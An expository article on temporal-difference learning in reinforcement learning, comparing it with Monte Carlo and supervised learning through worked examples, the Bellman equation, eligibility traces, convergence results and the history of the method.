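# Temporal-difference learning: predicting long-term reward, how it differs from supervised learning, and why its predictions can fulfil themselves

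## The problem of predicting reward that arrives late

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method for training a predictor of long-run reward. It adjusts each prediction towards the next one in time, so the predictor can learn before the final outcome is known. TD learning is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns from the consequences of its actions. The earliest known use is in Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. Richard Sutton later separated the idea from the larger systems it had been part of and proved the first theorems about it. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) presents it as a general way of learning to predict, as suitable for weather as for reward.

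In many reinforcement-learning systems, predictions guide the agent's actions, and those actions affect which rewards it receives. A prediction can therefore help cause the predicted outcome, or keep the agent from encountering evidence that would correct it.

### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is its situation as described to it, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board or a robot's position and battery charge. The agent takes an action and receives a reward, a single number for how good that step was. In chess, the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. Adding a small reward for each captured piece would give quicker feedback, but Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise against it because the agent might learn to capture pieces even when this loses the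 game. So when a designer rewards only the real goal, the reward often comes dozens of moves after the decision that led to it.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total of all later rewards, usually with distant ones discounted. Writing $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows step $t$, the return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 10, with no rewards after that. The return is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. One step later the 10 is nearer, so the return is 9, and one step after that it is 10. Each return equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the following return, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. In this example, $8.1 = 0 + 0.9 \times 9$.

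Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards never stop. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward counts.

The choice of $\gamma$ can decide which behaviour is better. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that provides wireless coverage to a crowd while its battery runs down. It can stay and collect reward now, or leave to recharge and collect more later. Suppose staying brings rewards of 5, 0 and 0 over three steps, and leaving brings 0, 0 and 10 (these numbers are invented). At $\gamma = 0.9$, leaving is worth 8.1 and staying is worth 5, so the drone should leave. At $\gamma = 0.5$, leaving is worth only 2.5, so it should stay.

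A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state. It may be random, giving each action a probability. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows a given policy afterwards:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the policy, $S_t$ for the state at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over everything chance might do. If the policy leads from some state to the rewards 0, 0, 10 half the time and to nothing at all the other half, the value of that state is 4.05, a return the agent will never actually see. Change the policy and the value changes too, even though the state is the same. (One can also speak of the value of an action in a state: the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy from then on.)

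The value of a state can be higher or lower than the immediate reward it yields. Sutton and Barto calculate values for an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid, with $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for each bump against the edge. Any move from one special square earns a reward of 10 but puts the agent beside the edge, where bumps are likely, so the square's value is only 8.8. Any move from a second special square earns 5 and puts the agent in a better spot, so that square's value is 5.3. The environment supplies rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values, and estimating them well is most of the difficulty of reinforcement learning.

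### Using the observed return as a label

Supervised learning is the obvious method to try first. The learner receives a training set of examples, each paired with a label, which is the correct answer supplied from outside. A photograph might be labelled with the name of the animal in it, or a house with its sale price. A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and for numerical predictions it is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

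The prediction depends on adjustable parameters, and gradient descent changes each of them a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Write $\hat v(s, w)$ for the prediction in state $s$ with parameters $w$, and $y$ for the label. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\,y - \hat v(s,w)\,]\,\nabla \hat v(s,w)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number, and the gradient $\nabla \hat v$ lists how much the prediction would change with each parameter. In the simplest case, the parameters are a table with one number per state, and the rule moves the entry for that state a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the label. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the label is 8.1, an entry of 5 becomes 5.31. The rule doesn't move the entry all the way because the next visit to the same state may bring a different label. When states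 share parameters, fitting one example perfectly also spoils the fit to others.

For long-term reward, though, no one gives the learner the correct value of a chess position. The learner can instead wait until the game or trip (called an episode) is over. All the rewards are then known, so it can compute the return that followed each state and use it as that state's label. The short run above, with rewards 0, 0 and 10, yields three training examples, with labels 8.1, 9 and 10 for the first, second and third states.

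Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the Monte Carlo method, and the observed return is the Monte Carlo target. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) describes it as the direct approach, which picks the value function from a class of candidates that has the smallest mean squared error against the returns in the data. This is ordinary least-squares regression, and when the value function is a table with one entry per state, each state's estimated value is the average of the returns that followed it.

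The value of a state is by definition the expected return, so for a fixed policy the Monte Carlo target is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average even if a single return is far off. The typical error of the average of $n$ independent returns shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as much experience. Sutton and Barto demonstrate the method on a simplified game of blackjack with 200 states and a fixed policy of asking for cards until the player's total reaches 20 or 21. After 500,000 simulated games, the averages approximated the true values very well. Simulated blackjack is close to ideal for this method because games are short, they always end, and half a million of them take very little computing time.

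### Single-step and multi-step prediction

Any prediction problem can be treated as supervised learning by pairing what the learner knew when it made each prediction with what eventually happened, then training on the pairs. Sutton objected that the pairs discard the order of events. To make the objection precise, he distinguished single-step from multi-step prediction. In single-step prediction, all the information about whether the prediction was correct arrives at once. In multi-step prediction, the outcome is revealed more than one step later, and partial evidence about it arrives along the way.

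Suppose a player reaches an unfamiliar position in a board game and tries to judge the chance of winning from it. The result may be thirty moves away, but the next few moves lead to other positions, some of which the player knows well. If the game reaches a position from which the player has nearly always lost, that is evidence against the unfamiliar position, available long before the result. A supervised learner that trains on pairs of positions and final scores does not use this evidence. Its training example for the unfamiliar position would be the same if the game had reached the same score through entirely different positions.

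Temporal-difference and supervised methods can differ only when at least one further prediction falls between the first prediction and the outcome. A temporal-difference method corrects a prediction towards whatever estimate comes next, but if $P_1$ is the only prediction, the next thing to come is the outcome $z$. Both methods then compute the same error, $z - P_1$, and make the same correction. The same holds for rewards. If the episode ends after one step, or $\gamma$ is 0, the return is just the next reward, so the Monte Carlo target is complete as soon as that reward arrives.

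Whether a problem is single-step can depend on how someone poses it. Forecasting on Monday whether it will rain on Tuesday is single-step if no observations come in between. Forecasting on Monday whether it will rain on Saturday is multi-step, because Tuesday's weather already bears on the answer. Sutton argued that most prediction problems in practice are multi-step. He included speech recognition, which researchers usually trained on isolated labelled patterns, because a listener naturally keeps revising a guess as the speech continues. He supported his claim with examples (elections and their polls, a year's economic performance, a baseball pitch in flight) rather than a count. Predicting reward that arrives late is a multi-step problem because of the delay.

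### What waiting costs

First, a learner that needs the final outcome before it can compute any correction must store every observation and prediction from the episode and process them all at the end. Sutton rearranged the supervised update so that the learner could accumulate it step by step, and proved that, for predictors linear in their parameters, the total change over an episode is exactly the same. If the longest possible episode has $M$ steps, the rearranged version needs, under many circumstances, only $1/M$ of the memory and peak computing speed. So the burden comes mostly from storing and processing observation-outcome pairs, and much less from using the outcome as the label.

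Delay is harder to remove. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the Monte Carlo target requires the whole episode, while the temporal-difference target is ready at every step. Sutton and Barto give the example of a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes the commuter is still stuck in traffic and expects the drive to take another 25, or 50 in total. The original estimate was clearly too low, but under the Monte Carlo method the commuter cannot revise it until they get home. This hardly matters for a short drive, but in a task with very long episodes, the agent may keep acting for a long time on predictions that its own experience has already shown to be wrong.

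The final outcome is also a noisy label. Suppose the unfamiliar board position always leads to a position from which the player wins only 10% of the time. (Sutton uses nearly the same example.) If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the true value of the unfamiliar position is 0.1, but every game labels it either 1 or 0. If the first game happens to be a win, the only label so far is 1, the value of a certain victory. The labels have a standard deviation of 0.3, so after nine games their average still has a typical error of 0.1, as large as the value itself. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes 900 games.

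Returns tend to vary more in longer episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the high variance of Monte Carlo returns to summing random rewards over an entire trajectory. If 100 rewards vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, their undiscounted sum has a standard deviation of 10. Most of that variation may have nothing to do with the state whose value the learner is estimating, but all of it goes into the label for that state.

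Finally, some tasks never end, so they never supply a label. A controller in a chemical plant runs indefinitely, and a robot with a long working life nearly does. Even a task that is supposed to end may not. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent has to cross a windy grid to reach a goal. If it adopts a policy that leaves it stuck in one square, the episode goes on forever, and a learner that waits for the end never finds out that the policy is bad.

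The economics survey concludes that Monte Carlo methods cannot handle continuing tasks. That is true of the method as usually defined, but discounting makes distant rewards count for little, so the learner could stop after some number of steps and ignore the rest. Bista writes that Monte Carlo learning must wait until *enough* future rewards are known, and that number depends heavily on $\gamma$. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, the part of the return left out after $k$ steps is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Keeping that below 0.1 takes 44 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 688 when it is 0.99. An agent meant to give weight to the far future would have to wait hundreds of steps for each label, and the label would include the noise of all those steps. Alternatively, the learner can stop after a single step and use its own current prediction for the rest of the return.

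## How a temporal-difference update works

Sutton contrasts temporal-difference learning with supervised learning using the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on the coming Saturday. On Monday she puts the chance at 50%, and on Tuesday, after another day of observations, she raises it to 75%. A supervised learner waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers its forecast for days like Monday depending on whether it rained. A temporal-difference learner raises its forecast for days like Monday on Tuesday, because Tuesday's forecast is higher.

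The update raises Monday's 50% forecast of rain on Saturday toward Tuesday's 75%, even if Saturday turns out dry. In that case, the forecasts must fall at some point later in the week, and each fall lowers the forecast for the kind of day that came just before it. Tuesday's forecast is also a guess, but it can serve as a target for Monday's because it rests on more evidence.

### The TD error

To turn this into a rule, let $V(s)$ be the learner's current estimate of the value of state $s$, stored as one entry in a table. At step $t$ the agent is in state $S_t$. It acts, receives the reward $R_{t+1}$ and arrives in state $S_{t+1}$. The TD error is

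$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

The first two terms are the bootstrapped target. They add the reward that actually arrived to the learner's own estimate of everything still to come, discounted by $\gamma$ for one step of delay. The last term is the prediction the learner made before the step. The update moves that prediction a fraction $\alpha$ (the step size) of the way to the target:

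$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

A positive TD error means that the step went better than the learner predicted. No rewards follow the end of an episode, so the terminal state's value is fixed at 0 and the last target is just the last reward. In the weather example, $\gamma$ is 1 and the only reward is 1, given on Saturday if it rains. Monday's TD error is $0 + 0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$, and with $\alpha$ at 0.1 the forecast for days like Monday rises from 50% to 52.5%.

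This rule is called TD(0), or one-step TD. The learner can apply it as soon as it observes the next reward and state, and can then discard the transition.

The "reward" can be something undesirable. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, follows the commuter from the traffic-jam example on an ordinary Friday drive that takes 43 minutes. The reward for each leg is the number of minutes it takes, and the value of a state is the expected time still to go, with no discounting. The last two columns, calculated from the chapter's figures, give the error each method would correct.

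| Situation | Minutes elapsed | Predicted minutes to go | TD error | Monte Carlo error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | +10 | +13 |
| Reaching the car, in rain | 5 | 35 | −5 | +3 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 15 | +5 | +8 |
| Behind a slow truck | 30 | 10 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the two methods change the estimate in opposite directions. The highway drive took less time than the commuter expected in the rain, so TD(0) shortens the estimate for setting out in the rain. The Monte Carlo method lengthens it, because the commuter later got stuck behind a truck. The truck probably had nothing to do with the rain.

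### A three-state chain

One-step TD can also be much slower than the Monte Carlo method. Suppose an agent always moves through three states, from A to B to C, and then reaches the end. The only reward is a 1 on leaving C, and $\gamma$ is 1, so the true value of every state is 1. All three estimates start at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

In the first episode, the step from A to B brings no reward and leads to a state with an estimate of 0. The TD error is $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$, so A's estimate doesn't change, and neither does B's on the step to C. On leaving C, the TD error is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, and C's estimate rises to 0.5. In the second episode, A's estimate stays at 0 because B's estimate is still 0 when A is updated. The step from B now leads to a state with an estimate of 0.5, so B's estimate rises to 0.25. C's estimate moves half of the remaining distance to 1 and reaches 0.75. A's estimate first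 changes in the third episode, because B's estimate is then above 0.

| After episode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

With the same step size, the Monte Carlo method sets all three estimates to 0.5 after one episode, because the return from each state was 1. After three episodes, all three are 0.875. TD(0) takes five episodes to bring the estimate for A to 0.5.

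The reason is the order of the updates. The learner corrects A towards B before B has learned anything from C, so information about the reward moves back by only one state per episode. In a chain of ten states, the first state's estimate would stay at exactly 0 for nine episodes and then rise by $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. (The chain flatters the Monte Carlo method, since its outcome never varies and the observed return is a label without noise.)

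Sutton pointed out that a learner could avoid the delay by working backwards through each finished episode. In the chain, it would raise the prediction for C to 0.5, then B to 0.25 and then A to 0.125, after a single episode. But it would have to store the episode and wait for the end, losing the practical advantage of updating at every step. This doesn't matter when learning from stored episodes, where Sutton expected the backward order to give the best predictions.

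### The Bellman equation

The estimates in the chain stop changing when each one equals the next reward plus the estimate that follows. The general form of this condition comes from the relation $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$ between successive returns. Averaging both sides over everything that can happen after state $s$ under the policy $\pi$ gives

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,]$$

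This is the Bellman equation, and there is one for each state. If rewards are discounted or episodes are sure to end, the true values are the only solution to these equations. Subtracting $v_\pi(s)$ from both sides shows that when the estimates are the true values, the expected TD error is zero in every state.

We can check this with the random walker on Sutton and Barto's five-by-five grid. The centre square has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. The walker is equally likely to move to each neighbour and earns no reward for the move. The average of the four values is 0.75, and multiplying it by the discount factor of 0.9 gives 0.675, which rounds to the centre square's value of 0.7.

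When an estimate is correct, the TD error is zero only on average. Suppose a player wins one time in ten from the last position before the game ends, and the estimate for that position is correctly 0.1. A win produces a TD error of 0.9 and a loss produces one of −0.1. These errors average to zero over many games, but each one changes the estimate, so with a fixed step size it keeps fluctuating around 0.1.

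Someone who knows every transition probability and reward can solve the Bellman equation with dynamic programming, a family of methods that needs no experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes dynamic programming and reinforcement learning as two ways of solving this equation. Dynamic programming averages over all possible next states and updates every state in each sweep, whereas reinforcement learning uses the transitions the agent experiences and updates only the state it was in. TD(0) learns from samples, as the Monte Carlo method does, and computes estimates from other estimates, as dynamic programming does.

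### From changes in prediction to the final error

TD errors compare successive predictions, and the Monte Carlo error compares a prediction with the final result. A short piece of algebra connects the two. Start with the Monte Carlo error, replace $G_t$ by $R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, then add and subtract $\gamma V(S_{t+1})$:

$$G_t - V(S_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\,[\,G_{t+1} - V(S_{t+1})\,]$$

The bracket on the right is the Monte Carlo error one step later, so the same substitution works on it, and on the one after that, until the episode ends at step $T$:

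$$G_t - V(S_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\,\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t-1}\,\delta_{T-1}$$

The final error is the discounted sum of the TD errors along the way. On the commuter's drive, the TD errors of 10, −5, 5, 3 and 0 add up to 13, which is how far the first estimate was off. When there is no discounting and the only reward is the outcome $z$, the identity takes the form in which Sutton first gave it. For predictions $P_1, \dots, P_m$ of the outcome, with $P_{m+1}$ defined as $z$ itself,

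$$z - P_t = (P_{t+1} - P_t) + (P_{t+2} - P_{t+1}) + \cdots + (P_{m+1} - P_m)$$

Each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. This is called a telescoping sum because it collapses like a folding telescope.

The identity is what allowed Sutton to accumulate the supervised update step by step, as mentioned earlier. Let the predictor be linear, so that $P_t$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in a feature vector $x_t$ that describes the situation at step $t$. The classic supervised method for such predictors is the Widrow-Hoff rule of 1960, which changes the weights by $\alpha(z - P_t)\,x_t$ for each prediction. Add up these changes over an episode, replace each error $z - P_t$ by its telescoping sum, and group the terms by the change in prediction they contain:

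$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \alpha\,(z - P_t)\,x_t \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha\,(P_{k+1} - P_k)\,(x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_k)$$

Both sides contain the same terms. On the left, the learner corrects each prediction for everything that happened afterwards, which it can only do at the end. On the right, it applies each change in prediction, as it occurs, to all the earlier predictions at once, using only a running total of the feature vectors. Sutton named the right-hand procedure TD(1), and his first theorem is that linear TD(1) makes the same weight changes per episode as the Widrow-Hoff rule. The algebra also works for a neural network, with gradients in place of feature vectors.

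The theorem assumes that the weights stay fixed until the episode ends. If the learner changes them at every step, part of the difference between two successive predictions comes from the new weights rather than new evidence. Sutton warned that in extreme cases this could make learning unstable, and recommended computing both predictions with the same weights.

TD(0) differs from supervised learning in how many earlier predictions it corrects each time the prediction changes. It corrects only the most recent one, whereas TD(1) corrects all of them equally.

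### Between one step and the whole episode

There are many methods between these two extremes. One way to construct them is to delay the bootstrapping. An $n$-step target includes the next $n$ rewards as they actually arrive, and only then the learner's estimate:

$$G_{t:t+n} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n})$$

With $n = 1$ this is the TD(0) target, and if $n$ reaches past the end of the episode it is the Monte Carlo target. In the three-state chain, a two-step learner sets both B and C to 0.5 after the first episode and leaves A at 0. A three-step learner sets all three to 0.5.

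A longer target depends less on the learner's own estimates. Sutton and Barto show that the expected $n$-step target is off by at most $\gamma^n$ times the largest error in the current value estimates. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a one-step target is guaranteed to reduce the worst error by at least 10% in expectation, and a ten-step target by at least 65%. However, the $n$-step target contains the randomness of $n$ rewards, and the learner has to wait $n$ steps and remember the states in between. On a random-walk test, intermediate values of $n$ gave the most accurate predictions.

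A learner can also average the targets for every $n$ instead of choosing one. TD(λ), which Sutton introduced in 1988, does this with a parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. The one-step target gets a weight of $1 - \lambda$, and each longer target gets λ times the weight of the one before. If λ is 0.8, the weights are 20%, 16%, 12.8% and so on until the episode ends, and the full return gets the remaining weight. TD(0) therefore uses only the one-step target, and TD(1) uses only the full return.

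Computed literally, this average would again require waiting for the end. Eligibility traces avoid the wait. Each state has a second number, its trace, which goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. When a TD error occurs, the learner changes every state's estimate by $\alpha$ times the error times that state's trace. With shared parameters $w$ there is one trace per parameter, collected in a vector $e_t$:

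$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + \nabla \hat v(S_t, w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t$$

If λ is 0.8 in the chain, the agent leaves C in the first episode with traces of 1 for C, 0.8 for B and 0.64 for A. The TD error of 1 then raises their estimates to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.32, whereas TD(0) would have changed only the estimate for C.

The traces produce exactly the same total change as the average over targets if the learner waits until the end of the episode to apply its changes. Learners usually apply them at every step, which makes the match only approximate. Sutton and Barto found that the two methods performed nearly identically on a 19-state random walk when the step size was well chosen, but the version with traces did much worse at larger step sizes. However, traces make it possible to use TD(1) on tasks that never end, where the ordinary Monte Carlo method has no final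 return to learn from.

### When TD(0) finds the right values

A learner that trains on its own guesses could conceivably settle on wrong ones, or never settle. When Sutton wrote his 1988 paper, nobody had proved that any temporal-difference method was stable or arrived at correct predictions. He proved it for linear TD(0), under these conditions:

- The process is an absorbing Markov chain. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, and every episode eventually ends (apart from exceptions with zero probability).
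- The feature vectors of the states are linearly independent, meaning that no state's vector is a weighted sum of the others. The predictor then has at least as many weights as there are states, and can represent any set of values exactly. A table is the simplest case.
- The outcomes have finite expected values.
- The learner updates its weights after each episode, with a step size below some positive limit that depends on the problem.

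Then, whatever the initial weights, the predictions converge in expected value to the true expected outcomes.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a table. Let $u_n$ be the list of expected value errors after $n$ episodes, one for each state. Let $Q$ contain the probabilities of moving from each non-final state to each other one, and let $D$ contain the expected number of visits to each state per episode. Then

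$$u_{n+1} = [\,I - \alpha D(I - Q)\,]\,u_n$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Sutton showed that $D(I-Q)$ is positive definite, a property which ensures that, for small enough $\alpha$, repeated multiplication by the bracket shrinks any list of errors to zero. In the three-state chain, B's new error is half its old error plus half of C's old error. B does inherit C's mistakes. But C's own error halves in every episode, because C is next to the real outcome, so B has less and less to inherit.

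This result establishes convergence only in expected value, so individual predictions can keep fluctuating. Sutton conjectured that stronger forms of convergence also hold. The second condition also rules out most large problems, which have far more states than weights. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy addressed that case in 1997. Sutton and Barto report that linear TD(0) still converges if the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule and the learner updates states in proportion to how often the policy visits them. However, it may not reach the best predictions that the features allow. For continuing tasks, its mean squared value error after convergence is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest achievable, a factor of 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the learner updates states in other proportions, the predictions can diverge.

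Linear prediction under a fixed policy is an exception to the claim in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that reinforcement-learning algorithms have no global convergence guarantees outside the tabular setting. The claim is a fair warning about neural networks, or about agents that keep changing their policy.

### From Samuel's checkers program to a general method

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, scored board positions with a weighted sum of features. After each pair of moves, the program adjusted the score of the earlier position towards a score it computed by searching ahead from the later one. Sutton and Barto trace his inspiration to Claude Shannon's 1950 suggestion that a chess program might improve its own scoring function during play. In animal psychology, a stimulus that regularly comes with food or pain comes to have a similar effect. Marvin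 Minsky had noticed in 1954 that this principle might be useful for learning machines, but Samuel did not refer to Minsky's work.

Samuel's method did not tie the score of a final position to the result of the game. A function that gives every position the same score would satisfy such a method perfectly, because successive scores would never differ, but it would be useless for choosing moves. Samuel tried to prevent this by fixing the weight of one feature, the program's advantage in pieces, but the other features could still cancel it out. The program sometimes got worse during long sessions of self-play, and Samuel found that resetting its largest weight to zero could get it improving again. He thought this freed the program from a local optimum. Sutton suggested that it may have dislodged scoring functions that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning. The program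 still learned to play well. Sutton wrote in 1988 that it came to rival human masters, but thirty years later he and Barto rated its play as good, though not expert.

Ian Witten first submitted what is now called tabular TD(0) in 1974 and published it in 1977, as part of an adaptive controller. He also sketched a proof of convergence, but Richard Sutton concluded that the theorem was apparently false. Sutton and Andrew Barto had arrived at similar rules from theories of animal learning, and came across Witten's paper only in 1981. By then they were combining temporal-difference learning with trial and error to balance a pole on a moving cart.

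All of these systems used temporal-difference learning to evaluate situations for a controller or a player. In 1988, Sutton separated the method from these systems, so it could be used to predict any quantity that accumulates over time. His examples include the number of steps before a random walk ends, the time until a balanced pole falls, and the total delay of a packet in a telecommunications network.

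The method needs a known relation between one prediction and the next. Suppose a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain exactly seven days later. Monday's forecast is about next Monday and Tuesday's is about next Tuesday, so the difference between them doesn't measure an error in either. Sutton's solution is to have the learner also forecast six days ahead, five days ahead and so on. Tuesday's six-day forecast is about the same day as Monday's seven-day forecast, so it can serve as that forecast's target.

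## How a bootstrapped target differs from a supervised label

TD(0) uses the same update rule as supervised learning, except that it replaces the label $y$ with the bootstrapped target $R_{t+1} + \gamma \hat v(S_{t+1},w)$. Sutton described the two as the same learning mechanism with different errors. The substitution changes the kind of problem the learner is solving, and the two methods generally learn different values from a limited amount of data.

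### The learner supplies part of the target

An observed return contains only rewards, so for a fixed policy it doesn't depend on the learner's predictions. A bootstrapped target combines one observed reward with the learner's estimate of the rewards that follow. In the three-state chain from A to B to C, the step out of A brings no reward, so the target for A is just the learner's estimate for B.

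The target also changes during learning. In the chain, the Monte Carlo label for B is 1 in every episode. The TD(0) target for B is 0 in the first episode, 0.5 in the second and 0.75 in the third, even though the agent makes the same step each time, because the estimate for C has changed.

When states share parameters, correcting a prediction can also change its target. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until the episode ends, and its predictor multiplies the number of steps left by a single weight $w$. Without discounting, the right weight is 1. If $w$ starts at 0, the prediction with two steps left is 0 and its target is $1 + 0 = 1$. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises $w$ to 0.2 and the prediction to 0.4. If the target were a fixed label of 1, the remaining error would be 0.6. But the new weight also raises the prediction with one step left from 0 to 0.2, so the target is now 1.2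 and the error is 0.8.

In this example the target moves towards the true value of 2, and the prediction eventually reaches the target. Many neural network systems slow this movement by computing targets with an older copy of the network, known as a target network.

### Half of a gradient

The supervised rule is gradient descent on half the squared difference between prediction and label. Deriving it takes one assumption, that the label doesn't depend on $w$. A bootstrapped target does depend on $w$, so the true gradient of half the squared TD error has an extra term:

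$$-\nabla\, \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_t^2 = \delta_t\,[\,\nabla \hat v(S_t,w) - \gamma \nabla \hat v(S_{t+1},w)\,]$$

TD(0) keeps only the first term in the bracket, so it accounts for the parameters' effect on the prediction but ignores their effect on the target. Sutton and Barto therefore call it a semi-gradient method.

TD(0) raises the weather forecaster's 50% forecast on Monday towards her 75% forecast on Tuesday, and leaves Tuesday's alone. Adding the missing term would give full gradient descent on the squared TD error. With a step size of 0.1, this would also lower the forecast for days like Tuesday to 72.5%, because that too brings the two forecasts closer together. But Tuesday's forecast rests on more evidence, so Monday's lower forecast is no reason to reduce it.

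The three-state chain shows that TD(0) doesn't follow the gradient of any fixed, smooth loss. The update to A is $\alpha[V(B) - V(A)]$, whose derivative with respect to $V(B)$ is $\alpha$. The update to B is $\alpha[V(C) - V(B)]$, whose derivative with respect to $V(A)$ is 0. If both updates followed the gradient of one smooth loss, these two derivatives would be equal, because the mixed second derivatives of a smooth function don't depend on the order of differentiation.

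In 1988 Sutton presented temporal-difference learning as a form of gradient descent. His loss was the average squared gap between each prediction and the true expected outcome. Nobody knows the true expected outcome, so the learner must use an estimate instead. Using the actual outcome gives the supervised rule, and using the next prediction gives TD(0), so the two methods have the same aim. However, the actual outcome is right on average and doesn't depend on the weights, so the supervised rule follows the true gradient on average. During learning, the next prediction is generally wrong on average and dependent on the weights. The 2018 textbook therefore states that bootstrapping methods are not true gradient descent, and credits the point to a 1993 paper by Barnard.

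The difference matters for what one can prove. With observed returns as labels and a suitably shrinking step size, gradient descent converges to a local optimum for any differentiable predictor, including a neural network. Bootstrapped targets come with no such general guarantee. Even the convergence of linear TD(0) needed a separate proof. When linear TD(0) does converge, it converges to the weights at which the average update is zero. With feature vectors $x_t$, these are

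$$w_{TD} = A^{-1}b, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[\,x_t(x_t - \gamma x_{t+1})^\top], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}x_t]$$

Sutton and Barto call this the TD fixed point. They still often prefer semi-gradient methods, because these typically learn much faster and can update at every step.

### Two answers from eight episodes

The two methods differ most clearly when the data are fixed. A learner can go through a finite batch of episodes repeatedly, applying the summed changes after each pass, until its estimates stop changing. With a small enough step size, TD(0) and the Monte Carlo method each converge to a single answer.

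Sutton and Barto compare the answers on a batch of eight episodes, without discounting. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.

Monte Carlo and TD(0) both give B a value of 0.75, since six of the eight visits to B led to a return of 1. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because the only visit to A led to a return of 0. TD(0) gives A a value of 0.75, because the only observed step from A led to B without a reward, and B has a value of 0.75.

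The Monte Carlo answer fits the data better, with zero error on the one return that followed A, compared with a squared error of 0.5625 for TD(0). But if what happens after B doesn't depend on how the process reached B, the single failure after A was bad luck that could equally have followed any other visit to B. In that case, 0.75 is the better prediction for the next visit to A.

The TD(0) answer follows from the condition for the estimates to stop moving. In a table, the estimate for a state stops changing when the TD errors recorded in that state add up to zero. Dividing by the number of visits gives

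$$V(s) = \bar R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\,V(s')$$

where $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward observed on leaving $s$, and $\hat P(s' \mid s)$ is the fraction of visits to $s$ after which the process moved to $s'$. This is the Bellman equation with observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. In the example, it reads $V(A) = 0 + V(B)$.

The observed frequencies define the maximum-likelihood Markov model, which is the one that makes the data most probable. For example, if a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its chance of heads is 0.7. TD(0) therefore arrives at the values that would be correct if this model were exactly right. Statisticians call this a certainty-equivalence estimate because it treats the fitted model as if it were certain. In the example, the model gives A a 100% chance of moving to B based on one observation.

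Sutton proved the general result in 1988 for linear predictors with linearly independent feature vectors, where the outcome arrives at the end of a sequence. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (Pavse, Durugkar and colleagues, 2020) writes out the extension to discounting and rewards at every step.

Pavse and colleagues also pointed out that batch TD(0) can be inaccurate because the observed frequencies reflect both the environment's behaviour and the actions the agent happened to take. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, but the batch contains the first action twice as often as the second. If the first action always earns 1 and the second always earns 0, batch TD(0) gives the state a value of 2/3. The true value is 1/2, which can be calculated because the policy's action probabilities are known. Pavse and colleagues correct the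 imbalance by multiplying each target by the action's probability under the policy and dividing by its observed frequency. The weights here are 0.75 and 1.5, and the estimate becomes 1/2. On three batch learning tasks, the correction produced lower value errors than ordinary TD(0).

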